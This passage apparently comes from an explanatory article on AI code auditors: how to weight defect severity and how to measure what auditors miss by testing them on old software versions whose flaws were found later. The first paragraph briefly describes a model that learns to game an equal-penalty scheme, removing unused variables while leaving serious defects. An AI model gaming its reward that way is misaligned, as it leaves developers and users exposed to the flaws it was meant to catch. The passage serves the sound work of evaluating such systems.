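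Another difficulty is telling serious defects from minor ones. In 2024, people saw signs of one PHP flaw but did not recognise the danger. An auditor that reports thousands of minor problems can also make an important one easy to miss. If a developer penalises every reported problem equally, a model might learn to remove unused variables while leaving serious defects that the auditor finds less often. The penalty has to reflect how much harm a defect could do, which can be hard to judge without trying to exploit it.

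Developers can estimate what an auditor misses by testing it on old versions of software whose flaws were discovered later. An auditor that had never been given a report of PHP2Shell could search the version of PHP from September 2026. This would be a fairer test than planting artificial defects, since real programmers wrote the flaws and real reviewers overlooked them. However, newer models may have been trained on reports of the flaws, so the most recently discovered flaws make the best test cases. The test also includes only flaws that somebody has found, and those are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden.
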